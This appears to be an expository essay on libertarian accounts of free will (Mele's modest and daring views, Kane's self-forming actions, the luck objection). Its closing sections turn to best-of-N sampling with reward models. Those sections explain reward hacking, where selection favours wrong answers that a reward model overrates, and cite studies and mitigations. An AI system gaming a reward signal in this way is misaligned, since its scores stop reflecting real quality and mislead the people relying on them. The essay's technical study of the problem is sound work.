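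Doyle finds support in animal behaviour, especially in a 2009 *Nature* article by the biologist Martin Heisenberg. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims with small rotating tails called flagella. It swims forward when they turn counterclockwise, and when they turn clockwise it tumbles and ends up facing in a random new direction. As it swims, receptors on its surface detect whether food or poison is becoming more concentrated. It keeps going if conditions are improving and tumbles again if they are not. Doyle calls this "behavioral freedom". He suggests that human free will evolved from it and that the main change was in how organisms select. Some animals select by instinct, and others also by learning. Some can predict the results of possible actions, and humans can also reflect on their values.

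The bacterium shows that random search can be useful, as Dennett had guessed, but pseudorandom tumbling would find food just as well. Doyle traces the first stage to both thermal and quantum noise, and thermal noise would exist in a deterministic world. Nobody blames a bacterium for going the wrong way, so random generation followed by selection can't be all there is to free will. Doyle would agree, since he attributes most of the difference between bacteria and people to the second stage, but compatibilists already thought that stage was important.

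Mele uses chance more cautiously than Doyle does. He lets it affect a few marginal considerations, whereas Doyle lets it supply the courses of action themselves. Doyle also treats it as settled that determinism is false.

### Was the decision up to her?

Libertarians often allow that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. For example, if you freely decide to press a button and that decision makes you press it, you press it freely. Mele calls such an action *indirectly* free, because it gets its freedom from an earlier free action. Typical libertarians add that there must also be *directly* free actions, which their immediate causes do not determine.

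On the modest account Nora's decision can be directly free even though her thoughts and her judgement determined it and no earlier free action of hers led to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both Mele and Ekstrom have to allow cases like this. If every determined decision needed an earlier free decision behind it, and that one could be determined too, the series would never begin. But incompatibilists do not usually allow them. Write $Np$ for "$p$ is true, and it was not up to Nora whether $p$". Many arguments for incompatibilism rely on a principle of roughly this form:

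$$Np,\quad N(p \rightarrow q) \quad\therefore\quad Nq.$$

It was not up to Nora whether the memory came to her, since its coming was not a free action and none of her free actions contributed to it. Suppose that, given everything else about her, the memory's arrival determines that she decides to speak to her colleague first. Incompatibilists generally hold that when one event determines another, it is not up to anybody whether the second follows if the first occurs. It follows that the decision was not up to Nora.

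A modest libertarian can avoid this result by rejecting the principle. But incompatibilists use the same principle against determinism, with the distant past in place of the memory. A modest libertarian who rejects it needs another reason to think that determinism rules out free will.

Ekstrom's view of the agent suggests that it may be harmless for part of Nora to determine her decision, and that the threat to her freedom comes from things entirely outside her doing so. A deterministic world always contains an outside cause that was enough to produce the decision, but Mele's and Ekstrom's worlds need not. This position is consistent, but it needs to explain why an outside cause matters so much. The obvious explanation is that Nora has no say over what happened before she was born, but she also had no say over whether the memory came to her.

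Mele describes another way out, which he calls soft libertarianism. A soft libertarian leaves open whether people could be free and responsible in a deterministic world but thinks that a more desirable kind of freedom requires determinism to be false. Soft libertarians want some of their decisions to start something, rather than be links in a chain that goes back nearly to the big bang. Because they don't claim that determinism rules out free will, they don't need the principle, but they also aren't libertarians in the usual sense. They also have to explain why the freedom they describe is more desirable.

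Clarke objects to deliberative accounts for a different reason. He thinks it is fundamental to libertarianism that a person can make a difference to how things go *in* performing a free action. When chance operates only during deliberation, the future is no longer open by the time Nora decides. Any difference was made earlier, when the memory did or did not come to her, and nothing she was doing then could count as choosing.

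### What does early chance add?

Libertarians say that an agent in a deterministic world lacks the control that free will requires, so they have to explain how chance could supply it. Philosophers call this the problem of enhanced control. R. E. Hobart (the pseudonym of Dickinson Miller, a student and friend of William James) stated this worry in 1934, writing that the absence of determination is "no gain to freedom, but sheer loss of it".

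Philosophers usually say, as Dennett did, that Hobart thought free will required determinism. Cyr argues that this is a misreading and notes that people often cite Hobart's title with "determinism" in place of "determination". On Cyr's reading, Hobart required only that the immediate causes of a free action determine it, and allowed chance elsewhere. Cyr imagines Daphne, who is deciding whether to get a coffee or smoke a cigarette. Hobart could count her as free even though there is chance in her psychology before and during her deliberation, because the deliberation determines her judgement that it would be best to smoke, the judgement determines her intention, and the intention determines that she lights up.

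A modest libertarian could also say that Daphne is free when her deliberation involves chance. If we remove the chance and leave everything else alone, she has the same thoughts, reaches the same judgement and smokes the same cigarette. Hobart, as Cyr interprets him, would say that she is still free. A modest libertarian would say that she isn't, although it is difficult to point to anything she can no longer do.

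Cyr rejects the "sheer loss" part of Hobart's claim, because it seems arbitrary to call a decision free if the person's judgement made it certain but unfree if the judgement made it 99.9% likely. But Cyr accepts that the absence of determination is no gain, and argues that this is the real worry behind the luck objection. Cyr's argument is mainly about chance at the moment of action. The case that early chance adds control is even weaker, because Mele designed it to leave proximal control unchanged.

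Mele does not regard this as an objection. When Clarke complained that theories like his add no positive power to what compatibilists already offer, Mele replied that he had always planned to combine compatibilist control with chance. He added that libertarians who want more must show that what they want is coherent. Given this reply, "ultimate control" is a slightly misleading name, since such control does not enable Nora to do anything.

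Harrison (2005), in *Free will and luck*, defends a similar idea in terms of ownership rather than control. On Harrison's view, people have as much control in a deterministic world as in an indeterministic one, but determinism takes away a kind of ownership of what they do, which they can have only if they are exposed to a certain kind of luck. This answers the objection by giving up the claim that chance enhances control. It would be more persuasive if it were clear why an event that Nora had no part in makes the decision more hers. The chance event means that the distant past doesn't determine her decision, but that doesn't obviously make the decision her own.

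Other philosophers have tried to show that chance does contribute something positive. Law, in *What Does Indeterminism Offer Agency?*, discusses Christopher Franklin's suggestion that indeterminism provides opportunities. A pianist stranded in a desert still has the ability to play but no opportunity, and so has less control over how to spend the afternoon. Franklin thinks determinism similarly deprives people of opportunities to do otherwise. Law objects that it is unclear how adding randomness would restore these opportunities.

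Law's own answer concerns explanation. Imagine a row of 1,000 dominoes in which each one that falls is certain to knock over the next. We can explain why the last one fell by saying how they were arranged and that the first one fell. Mentioning the 501st adds nothing. Now suppose that the 500th domino has only a 70% chance of knocking over the 501st. Given only the arrangement and the first domino's fall, the last domino has a 70% chance of falling. Adding that the 501st fell raises this to 100%, so the best explanation must include it. Law argues that undetermined decisions have the same place in the history of the world as the 501st domino's fall has in this row. If a thief's undetermined decision to steal from a church collection leads to the closure of a shelter that the church supports, the best explanation of the closure must include something about the thief's agency.

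This works better for chance at the moment of choice than for Mele's early chance. In Nora's case, the 501st domino is the arrival of the memory. Her judgement and decision are the 502nd and 503rd, and a full explanation could leave them out because they follow from what came before. So the best explanation has to mention something that happened in Nora's mind, but it doesn't have to mention anything she decided.

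### Mele's later view

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele offered libertarians a second account, which allows chance at the choice itself. He called it "daring" to distinguish it from the modest one. In *Two Libertarian Theories* (2017), he explains that a daring libertarian believes in free actions that nothing determines at any time before they happen. Mele is still agnostic but says he would hold this view if he were a libertarian.

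The daring view has to answer the luck objection directly. Mele warns against trying to escape it by saying that the conflict between a person's reasons is settled 200 milliseconds before the choice and determines the choice from then on. If two worlds with the same past still differ in which reasons prevail, the luck remains and just occurs 200 milliseconds earlier. The modest account therefore depends on chance occurring where the agent was not exercising any control to begin with, not merely on its occurring earlier.

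Mele answers on the daring libertarian's behalf that people shape their own probabilities. What they do now affects what they are likely to do later, whereas a die's past rolls don't affect its next roll. Suppose Nora judges it best to report her colleague but has a one-in-ten chance of deciding to keep quiet instead. Those odds partly reflect earlier occasions when she spoke up or kept quiet, and if she acted freely then, she has some responsibility for the odds she faces now. Mele thinks this responsibility can build up over a lifetime.

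Those earlier choices were also partly a matter of chance, and so were the ones before them, back to a child's first free decision. Mele accepts this and looks at how the process could begin. *A Daring Soft Libertarian Response to Present Luck* (2006), a chapter of his book, considers how newborn babies, who do not yet act intentionally, may develop into responsible adults. The first free decisions would be those of a fairly young child, who bears very little responsibility for anything. For example, a small boy might decide not to snatch a toy from his sister, although until that moment there was a chance that he would. Mele finds it implausible that the boy deserves no credit at all. Kane similarly appeals to the gradual growth of responsibility.

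That seems right about the boy, but the growth of responsibility can also magnify luck. Imagine many children who start out exactly alike, each with a 50% chance of leaving the toy alone. Suppose that whenever a child resists, the chance of giving in next time falls by a tenth of its value, and whenever a child gives in, the chance of resisting falls by a tenth of its value. A child who happens to resist ten times in a row then has an 83% chance of resisting the next time, and one who happens to give in ten times in a row has a 17% chance. If $p$ is a child's present chance of resisting, the average chance next time is

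$$p\,[1 - 0.9(1-p)] + (1-p)(0.9\,p) = p,$$

so the average stays at 50% while the individual children move apart. In the long run about half of them become almost certain to resist and the other half almost certain to give in, though nothing distinguished them at the start.

Real children have parents who correct them when they snatch, so their habits need not grow unchecked like this. Mele can also say that the children in the example helped to shape who they became through many small choices. But this requires the first choices to be, to some small degree, the child's own doing despite the chance involved. Someone who denies that they are will see only a long series of lucky or unlucky draws. Mele supports the claim that they are by judging that the boy deserves some credit, but a compatibilist would judge the same of a boy in a deterministic world. So the example gives some reason to think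 that chance does not cancel credit, but no reason to think that it adds any.

The idea of shaping one's own probabilities can also help the modest account, because people have some influence over which thoughts are likely to occur to them. If Nora has spent years trying to remember the kindness others showed her, her own free actions contributed to the memory's arrival, so its arrival was up to her in the sense relevant to the objection. The objection still applies to her earliest decisions, which have no such history.

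## Kane's self-forming actions

Unlike Mele's modest account, Robert Kane's theory places chance in the choice itself, at moments when a person is torn between two courses of action and has good reasons for both. It is therefore not a two-stage model in Dennett's sense, in which chance affects only which considerations come to mind. But Kane did not think the two-stage model was wrong, and he included a version of it in his first book on free will.

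### Why early chance was not enough

In *Free Will and Values* (1985), which the Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* quotes at length, Kane supposed that the brain contains neurons so finely balanced that each has an even chance of firing within a short interval. A dozen of them can fire or stay silent in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Kane pictured these combinations as places on a spinning wheel. Most places would bring something to mind, such as a memory or an image, and some would bring up nothing. The wheel would spin until it landed on something worth considering, which the person would then assess and accept or reject.

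This is much like Dennett's consideration-generator with a mechanism added. Kane called two-stage models a "significant piece in the overall puzzle" of libertarian freedom, but he thought they suited only practical decisions. In his view, moral choices and choices between present desires and long-term interests needed chance in the decision itself.

In *A Contemporary Introduction to Free Will* (2005), Kane explained what he thought two-stage models lacked. Mike is deciding whether to take a holiday in Hawaii or Colorado. He may suddenly remember a lively nightclub in Honolulu, or his doctor's warning about too much sun. If chance settles which of these occurs to him, nobody could have predicted his choice from the facts before he began to deliberate, yet the choice can still be rational. Kane granted that this gives libertarians some of what they want, including an open future. But he objected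 that Mike doesn't control which thoughts chance brings him, and that his existing beliefs and desires then determine how he reacts to them. For free will, Kane wrote, Mike would have to be able to "control which of the chance events occur".

Doyle objects that Kane wants a decision to involve chance and also wants the person to control that chance. This does sound contradictory, and much of Kane's later work tries to show how a person could bring about an event that nothing determined.

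### Ultimate responsibility

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, derives the demand from a condition he calls ultimate responsibility. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If someone's character and motives are enough to explain a choice, that person is ultimately responsible for the choice only if they are at least partly responsible, through earlier voluntary choices, for having them. Kane compares this to Aristotle's claim that if a man is responsible for the wicked acts that flow from his character, he must once have been responsible for forming that character.

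In another essay, *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, Kane applies the condition to an example of Dennett's. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he said he could do no other. Dennett argued that Luther was taking full responsibility for the act, so responsibility does not require an alternative. Kane agrees that Luther could have been responsible even if his character determined what he did, provided he had formed that character through earlier struggles in which he could have chosen differently.

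Suppose that each of those earlier choices also had a sufficient cause. Luther would have to be responsible for that cause through some still earlier choice, and so on without end. Since nobody has made infinitely many choices, Kane concludes that some of a person's choices must have had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls these self-forming actions, and only they have to be undetermined. Luther's act could be free because he did it from a will that he had helped to form. Kane also accepts that people in a deterministic world could act freely in an everyday sense, voluntarily and without coercion.

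Ultimate responsibility requires more than Mele's ultimate control. Dennett's Jones would have ultimate control if her generator were undetermined. But once considerations A to F had occurred to her, they and her values were enough to produce her choice of Swarthmore. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, she must also have helped shape her values, and chance in the generator does not mean that she did.

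### The businesswoman in a hurry

Kane's usual example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but she is ambitious and feels that she can't miss the meeting. She makes an effort of will to overcome the temptation to go on. Doyle points out that she could phone for an ambulance, the sort of option that a good first stage might supply.

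According to Kane, this effort has no exact strength. In 1985 he pictured it as an air bubble in a carpenter's level. The person chooses to act from duty if the bubble rises past an upper line, and from self-interest if it sinks past a lower one. Self-interest pulls the bubble down like gravity, and its position relative to the lines is not exact. He later compared the effort to an electron approaching a thin barrier. Whether the electron gets through is undetermined, because its position and momentum are not both definite.

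Kane suggests that inner conflict causes chaos in the brain, in the technical sense that tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. Chaos can be fully deterministic, but it might amplify undetermined quantum events in single neurons until they affect the whole process. Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who sees no evidence of quantum entanglement in the nervous system but says that nobody can rule out this kind of amplification. Kane treats whether it happens as an empirical question that no philosophical theory can settle.

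Kane also argues that open alternatives are not enough for free will. In one example, God fixes everyone's motives and purposes, but chance sometimes makes people's actions go wrong. A man who wants black coffee presses the button for coffee with cream because of an undetermined event in his brain. Although he could have done otherwise, he could not have *willed* otherwise. Kane therefore adds "plurality conditions", which require that a person performing a self-forming action be able to choose in more than one way voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons.

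The businesswoman meets these conditions because she already has reasons on both sides. Her choice also settles which reasons she more wants to act on, and Kane calls such choices "will-setting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether settling this preference helps her control the choice. On theories like Kane's, control depends on how a choice comes about, so a preference that the choice produces comes too late to add control. Haji makes the related objection that the decision can't explain why certain reasons prevailed, since those reasons explain the decision.

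### Can two efforts be exactly alike?

The luck objection seems to apply to her directly, since she could stop to help in one world and go on to her meeting in another with the same past and the same laws.

In 1996 Kane replied that the comparison made no sense, because if her effort has no exact strength, there is no fact about whether she made exactly the same effort in both worlds. He thought chance would undermine control in a world where everything had an exact value and some events were simply undetermined, but not where chance arises from this kind of indeterminacy.

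Randolph Clarke disputed the claim that indeterminacy rules out exact sameness. Kane's comparison with physics supports Clarke, because physicists can prepare two electrons in the same quantum state even though neither has an exact position. Haji and Mele argued that the objection works just as well if the two worlds are only as similar as the indeterminacy allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that one can leave out the second world and say that nothing before the choice explains why the businesswoman chose one way and not the other. Kane's reply makes the objection harder to state precisely, but it doesn't identify anything about her that made the difference.

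### The glass tabletop

Kane's next reply relies on her *trying* to do something. He imagines a husband who, while arguing with his wife, swings his arm down on her favorite glass tabletop, trying to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves affect the force of the blow, so whether the glass will break is not settled until his arm lands. If it does break, he is clearly responsible, and blaming chance would be a poor excuse. In cases like this, Kane says, chance is an obstacle that the person overcomes, much like background noise to someone working on a hard mathematical problem.

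The husband's will isn't divided, however. If the glass survives, that is an accident, and he gets no credit. Similarly, if the businesswoman tried only to help, going on to the meeting would look like a failure rather than a choice. Kane had said that if she went on, she did not allow her effort to succeed, since she also wanted it to fail.

From 1999, he proposed instead that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on. Kane pictures two networks of neurons, one fed by her moral reasons and the other by her ambition. Each creates noise that hinders the other, and she chooses when activity in one network reaches a threshold. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, against resistance from her own will.

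The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it makes sense to say, as Kane does, that an agent tries to make two competing choices at once. People often try to decide *whether* to do something, but it is unclear what it would mean to try to make one particular choice. It also seems irrational to try to make two choices that are obviously incompatible.

Even if the businesswoman can make both efforts, they don't remove the luck. Imagine a man who brings a hammer down on each of two glass tables at once, in circumstances that guarantee that exactly one will break but leave it to chance which. He is responsible for breaking whichever table breaks, but it is luck that he broke the dining table rather than the coffee table. The businesswoman's two efforts could similarly make her responsible for her choice, but they couldn't explain why she left the victim rather than helping, because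 she would have made both efforts either way. The luck matters much more in her case, because she would deserve blame for leaving and praise for helping, while it hardly matters which table the man breaks.

Clarke and Mele found a more basic gap in Kane's tabletop argument. We hold the husband responsible partly because we assume he swung his arm freely. If a device in his brain had forced him to try to break the glass, his success would not make him responsible. So the businesswoman's efforts can help make her choice free only if those efforts are themselves free.

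Kane accepted that a person must be responsible for her efforts. He argued that she usually is, because her earlier free choices shaped the character and motives behind those efforts, and because people generally endorse the choice when such an effort succeeds. But endorsing the result of an effort afterwards can't make someone responsible for having made it. The appeal to earlier choices brings back the regress, since no free choices came before a person's first self-forming action. Kane said that people are responsible for those first efforts too, but according to the encyclopedia, his only explanation of how is the appeal to endorsement.

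Kane has another answer, which Haji reports in discussing a similar view. An effort need only be free in a sense that compatibilists accept, which might mean that nobody is coercing or secretly controlling the person. This stops the regress, but if that kind of freedom is enough to make someone responsible for an effort, a compatibilist will ask why it isn't enough for a choice. A libertarian can reply that efforts only express a character, while self-forming choices create one, and that in a deterministic world genes and environment would settle what that character was. Haji does not think a compatibilist has any reason to accept this distinction.

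### One effort at a time

Kane later gave up the idea that the agent makes two efforts at once. His new example is a thief thinking of robbing a church poor box, but the account also applies to the businesswoman. Suppose her reasons at first incline her to go on to the meeting but don't settle the matter. She makes an effort to choose to go on, but her conscience resists, making it uncertain whether the effort will succeed. If it fails, she hasn't yet chosen either option. Kane treats the failure as a sign that her conscience matters to her more than she had supposed and that she should think again. She may later make an effort to choose either option.

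Kane says that the luck objection therefore starts from a false assumption. He never needed the claim that opposite choices could follow from exactly the same reasoning. At any moment, the only thing left open is whether the agent will make the choice she is then inclined to make. This is an improvement because it rules out the case that troubled Steward, in which someone like Joe reasons his way to one decision and then makes the opposite one with no new thought.

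Haji replies that the problem has only moved. In one world her effort to choose to go on succeeds, and in another with the same past it fails. She makes the same effort in both, so the effort can't explain the different results. The consequences can be just as serious as before. Suppose the first effort has a 70% chance of success, and whenever it fails she thinks again and ends up helping. Then she abandons the victim in 70% of cases and helps in 30%. Her second thoughts explain why she helps once the first effort has failed, but nothing about her explains why it failed.

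The revision also fits awkwardly with the plurality conditions. During the effort, her only alternative to making the choice is failing to make it, which she doesn't do voluntarily and for reasons. Haji notes that if the failure is a breakdown in her agency, the conditions are not met. Kane can say that the conditions apply to her deliberation as a whole, during which she could have come to choose either option. But the outcome may then depend on whether an effort happened to fail.

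In his latest version, Kane also says more about the agent. He argues that beliefs and desires are not enough to produce an action, and borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber realizes that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. According to Kane, the climber is not guiding the process. Kane sees an agent as a complex system that steers some of its own processes towards a goal and corrects errors along the way.

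This explains well why the climber's slip was not an action. It explains the businesswoman's case less well because, as Haji points out, she exercises the same power in both worlds. Kane also accepts that this kind of guidance is possible in a deterministic world, so it can't be what chance adds.

John Lemos has suggested that people make one set of reasons prevail by deciding how much weight to give them. Someone choosing between Hawaii and Colorado might give more weight to surfing than to mountain views, and so choose Hawaii. Lemos holds that people assign these weights intentionally and that nothing determines which weights they assign. This gives the agent a role in settling the choice, but Haji asks what explains the weighting. If the same person with the same past could have given more weight to the mountains, then luck enters at the weighting instead of at the choice.

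### Who controls the neurons?

Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, raises the problem at the level of the brain. Whether the businesswoman's effort succeeds depends partly on whether certain undetermined neurons fire, and Kane concedes that she doesn't control this. He replies that people don't manage their actions neuron by neuron and need only control large processes that can reach their goals even if some neurons interfere.

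Moore answers that the agent has no more control over the large processes than over the small ones. She can't find the relevant groups of neurons in her brain, and wouldn't know how to activate them if she could. If her effort is one of these processes, she is like a runaway car with no driver, which can't control its course as its steering pulls it one way and the wind pulls it the other.

This argument would apply equally to a brain with no chance in it, where people are just as unable to locate their neurons, so it isn't a special problem for Kane. A compatibilist would say that the businesswoman controls what she does *through* these processes and doesn't have to control them from outside, and Kane can say the same. Moore thinks Kane's best hope is to treat efforts as distinct from the physical processes that give rise to them, but notes that Kane never clearly takes that position.

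### Choosing without a complete explanation

Kane concedes that the luck objection is partly right. A person's past and reasons can't completely explain a self-forming action, so the action remains somewhat arbitrary. He thinks we can learn something about free will from this arbitrariness, and compares it to writing a novel. The heroine faces a crisis, and nothing written so far settles how she will act. The novelist has to make a judgement that fits the heroine's past but doesn't follow from it. People who form themselves are like both the novelist and the heroine. Their reasons are good enough to make the choice sensible, but not strong enough to make the alternative unreasonable. They can take responsibility for the choice as an experiment whose justification lies partly in the future.

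Dennett's Jones also settled for reasons that were good enough, but she could have thought of another consideration that changed her mind. The businesswoman's deliberation need not be missing any consideration. The comparison with the novelist assumes the kind of control that the objection disputes. We credit the novelist with the heroine's decision because we take the novelist to control what goes on the page.

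Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, argue that the missing explanation is harmless. They say Mele's version of the luck objection assumes, without argument, that people can't control what happens unless something earlier explains it. As a counterexample, they describe a man in a jewellery store who is torn between stealing an expensive necklace and leaving it alone, and decides to steal it. Nothing in his past explains why he decided this way rather than the other. Yet he experiences the decision as something he does, not as something that comes out of the blue, and he believes he could have decided otherwise.

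They also think Mele described Bob and his coin toss misleadingly, as if Bob made his effort and then waited to see what he would decide. A libertarian would say that Bob was still active at noon and made the decision himself, whether he changed his mind or gave in to temptation.

Widerker and Schnall are right that lack of explanation differs from lack of control, and that an argument from one to the other needs a further premise. The counterexample is weaker, because the thief could have the same experience in a deterministic world, where by libertarian standards he could not have decided otherwise. The experience therefore doesn't show that he has the control in question. Their theory also differs from Kane's. They hold that earlier events do not cause free decisions, and that a decision is an act because of what it is in itself, not because of how it came about. Kane holds that the businesswoman's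 effort causes her choice. He can accept their point about explanation, but he still has to say how an effort that might equally have failed gives her control over whether it succeeds.

### A machine on Kane's pattern

An AI system that followed Kane's account would have to leave its final selection undetermined. Best-of-N does not, because a scorer with no randomness always picks the same answer from the same set. A closer analogue would be a randomised selector, which is more likely to pick higher-scoring options but isn't certain to.

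One way to build such a selector is to add random noise to each option's score and take the highest total, much as noise affects the contest between Kane's two networks. If the noise for each option is independent and follows a standard Gumbel distribution, the selector's probabilities are exactly those of the softmax formula at a temperature of 1. Suppose that helping the victim scores 2 and going to the meeting scores 1. The selector would then choose to help with probability

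$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73.$$

This kind of randomness is easy to add, but Kane's account requires more. The noise would have to be undetermined, not pseudorandom. The system would need its own reasons for each option, not just a number attached to it. Its choice would also have to affect what it favoured later, as the businesswoman's choice helps make her someone who stops or someone who walks on.

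## Best-of-N: sampled answers and actions picked by a separate scorer

In best-of-N, as in Dennett's Valerian model, chance comes before selection. A language model samples N answers independently, and the system returns the one that a separate scorer rates highest.

The candidates are normally complete answers. The system keeps one and discards the rest, whereas Dennett's Jones weighed all her considerations together.

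### With a perfect selector

Suppose each draw has a chance $p$ of being correct, and the selector always recognises a correct answer when there is one. The system then fails only if all N draws are wrong, so its chance of success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16, so a model that is wrong four times in five becomes nearly reliable without being changed.

The formula applies to one question at a time. A model that scores 20% on a test might have a one-in-five chance on every question, in which case sixteen draws would raise that to 97%. Or it might always get a fifth of the questions right and never get the others, in which case more draws would not help.

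Selection can't return an answer that the generator never sampled. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection with two other ways of raising a system's scores, training the model and rewriting its instructions. Both change what the generator is likely to write. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so whether it finds a rare answer depends on how likely the generator was to write it and how many answers are sampled. This also applies to bad answers. If one draw in a thousand produces a wrong answer that the selector mistakenly scores highly, at least one such answer will appear among four candidates 0.4% of the time and among a thousand candidates 63% of the time.

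### How far selection can move the output

A common measure of how much selection changes a system's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the generator's probability of writing answer $y$, and $\pi_N(y)$ is the probability that best-of-N returns it, the divergence is the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

over the answers that best-of-N returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

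When every answer has a different score and the generator hardly ever writes the same answer twice, the value is easy to work out. Rank all the answers the generator might write by score, and let $u$ be the share of its output that scores below a given answer. That answer can win only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and it has N chances to be drawn. Selection therefore makes it $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. Among winning answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the divergence comes to

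$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and only 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often used as if it were always exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a selector prefers 1. Best-of-N returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability $1/2^N$. Once the system almost always returns 1, more draws hardly change its output, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

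Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner scores higher than one fresh draw from the generator at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, because the fresh draw is as likely as any other to be the best of all $N+1$. The limit is 80% at $N = 4$ and 94% at $N = 16$. But the comparison uses the selector's own scores, and a higher-scoring answer is not necessarily a better one.

### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

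When no program can check an answer, the selector is often a reward model, a network whose score is meant to predict quality and which is usually trained on human judgements of which answer is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a proxy for human preference and describes a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They measured quality with a stronger reward model and found that optimising hard against a weaker one eventually lowered the measured quality. This happened both when they trained a model on the weaker model's scores and when they only used those scores to select among samples.

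This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the selector without being good by the standard the score stands for. Best-of-N can produce it without any intention to cheat, despite the word "hacking". The generator has no access to the scores, and picking the highest-scoring candidate is enough to favor candidates that the selector overrates.

A reward model's errors affect which answer is selected only if they change the order of the answers. If it scores every answer ten points too high, the same answer still ranks first.

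Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy changed as N grew, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and then fell to 1.7%.

They reasoned that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, and that a large N turns up more of these. So they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each score. This kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% even at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer, meaning the one with the smallest prediction error. This gave 22.1% at N = 512, much better than picking the answer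 the reward model scored highest.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) addresses why accuracy can rise at first and then fall as more candidates are sampled. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on the average scores of the two groups, but with many it depends on the upper tails, meaning how often each group produces an extremely high score.

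If the scores in a group follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $m$ scores is roughly

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}.$$

The mean counts once, while the spread is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing. So the group with the wider spread wins in the end, even if its average is lower. For normally distributed scores there are four main cases:

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
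|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls |

Yano and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for the case in which accuracy rises and then falls. To estimate where the incorrect answers catch up, they set the two highest scores equal, using subscripts $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong:

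$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log N}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

Solving for N gives

$$N^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviation of incorrect answers' scores is larger by 0.5, the exponent is $4/(2\times 0.25)=8$, and $N^*$ is $e^8$, or about 3,000 samples. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If the gap were 1 point instead of 2, the exponent would be 2 and the crossover would come at about 7 samples.

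The formula also leaves out how many of the answers are correct. Yano and colleagues report that $N^*$ fell close to the best N in their simulations, but it can overshoot badly. With the same gaps, standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and one answer in five correct, direct calculation shows accuracy rising from 20% with a single draw to a peak of about 63% near N = 50, then dropping to a little over 40% by N = 3,000. So $N^*$ is better read as a rough guide to when the wrong answers take over than as advice on how many samples to draw.

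### How common is the problem?

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 sampled answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but incorrect answers had the wider spread, a pattern that predicts accuracy will rise and then fall as N grows.

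That figure describes what would happen if N grew without limit. With one of the better reward models, accuracy over the whole collection rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192 and was still climbing. Over the same range, accuracy on the problems where reward hacking occurred fell from 16% to 5%, but gains on the other problems hid this loss in the average.

Yano and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping early. After each batch of samples, the rule fits two normal curves to the scores, then treats the higher-scoring group as correct and the lower-scoring group as incorrect. Sampling stops if the lower group is more spread out than the higher one and N has passed the estimated crossover. With the same reward model, the rule used 28% fewer samples at N = 8,192 and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 5% to 9%, still below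 the accuracy with 32 samples.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Whether or Where?* that failures were rare at the values of N people are more likely to use. They point out that at N = 64, about half of winning answers come from the top 1% of the generator's output by score. A standard test of a reward model averages over all of its scores, so it can easily miss a fault that affects only the top 1%.

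One study examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on one set of Python programming problems. In one of them, accuracy clearly rose and then fell, peaking at N = 2 and losing about 6 percentage points by N = 32. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start.

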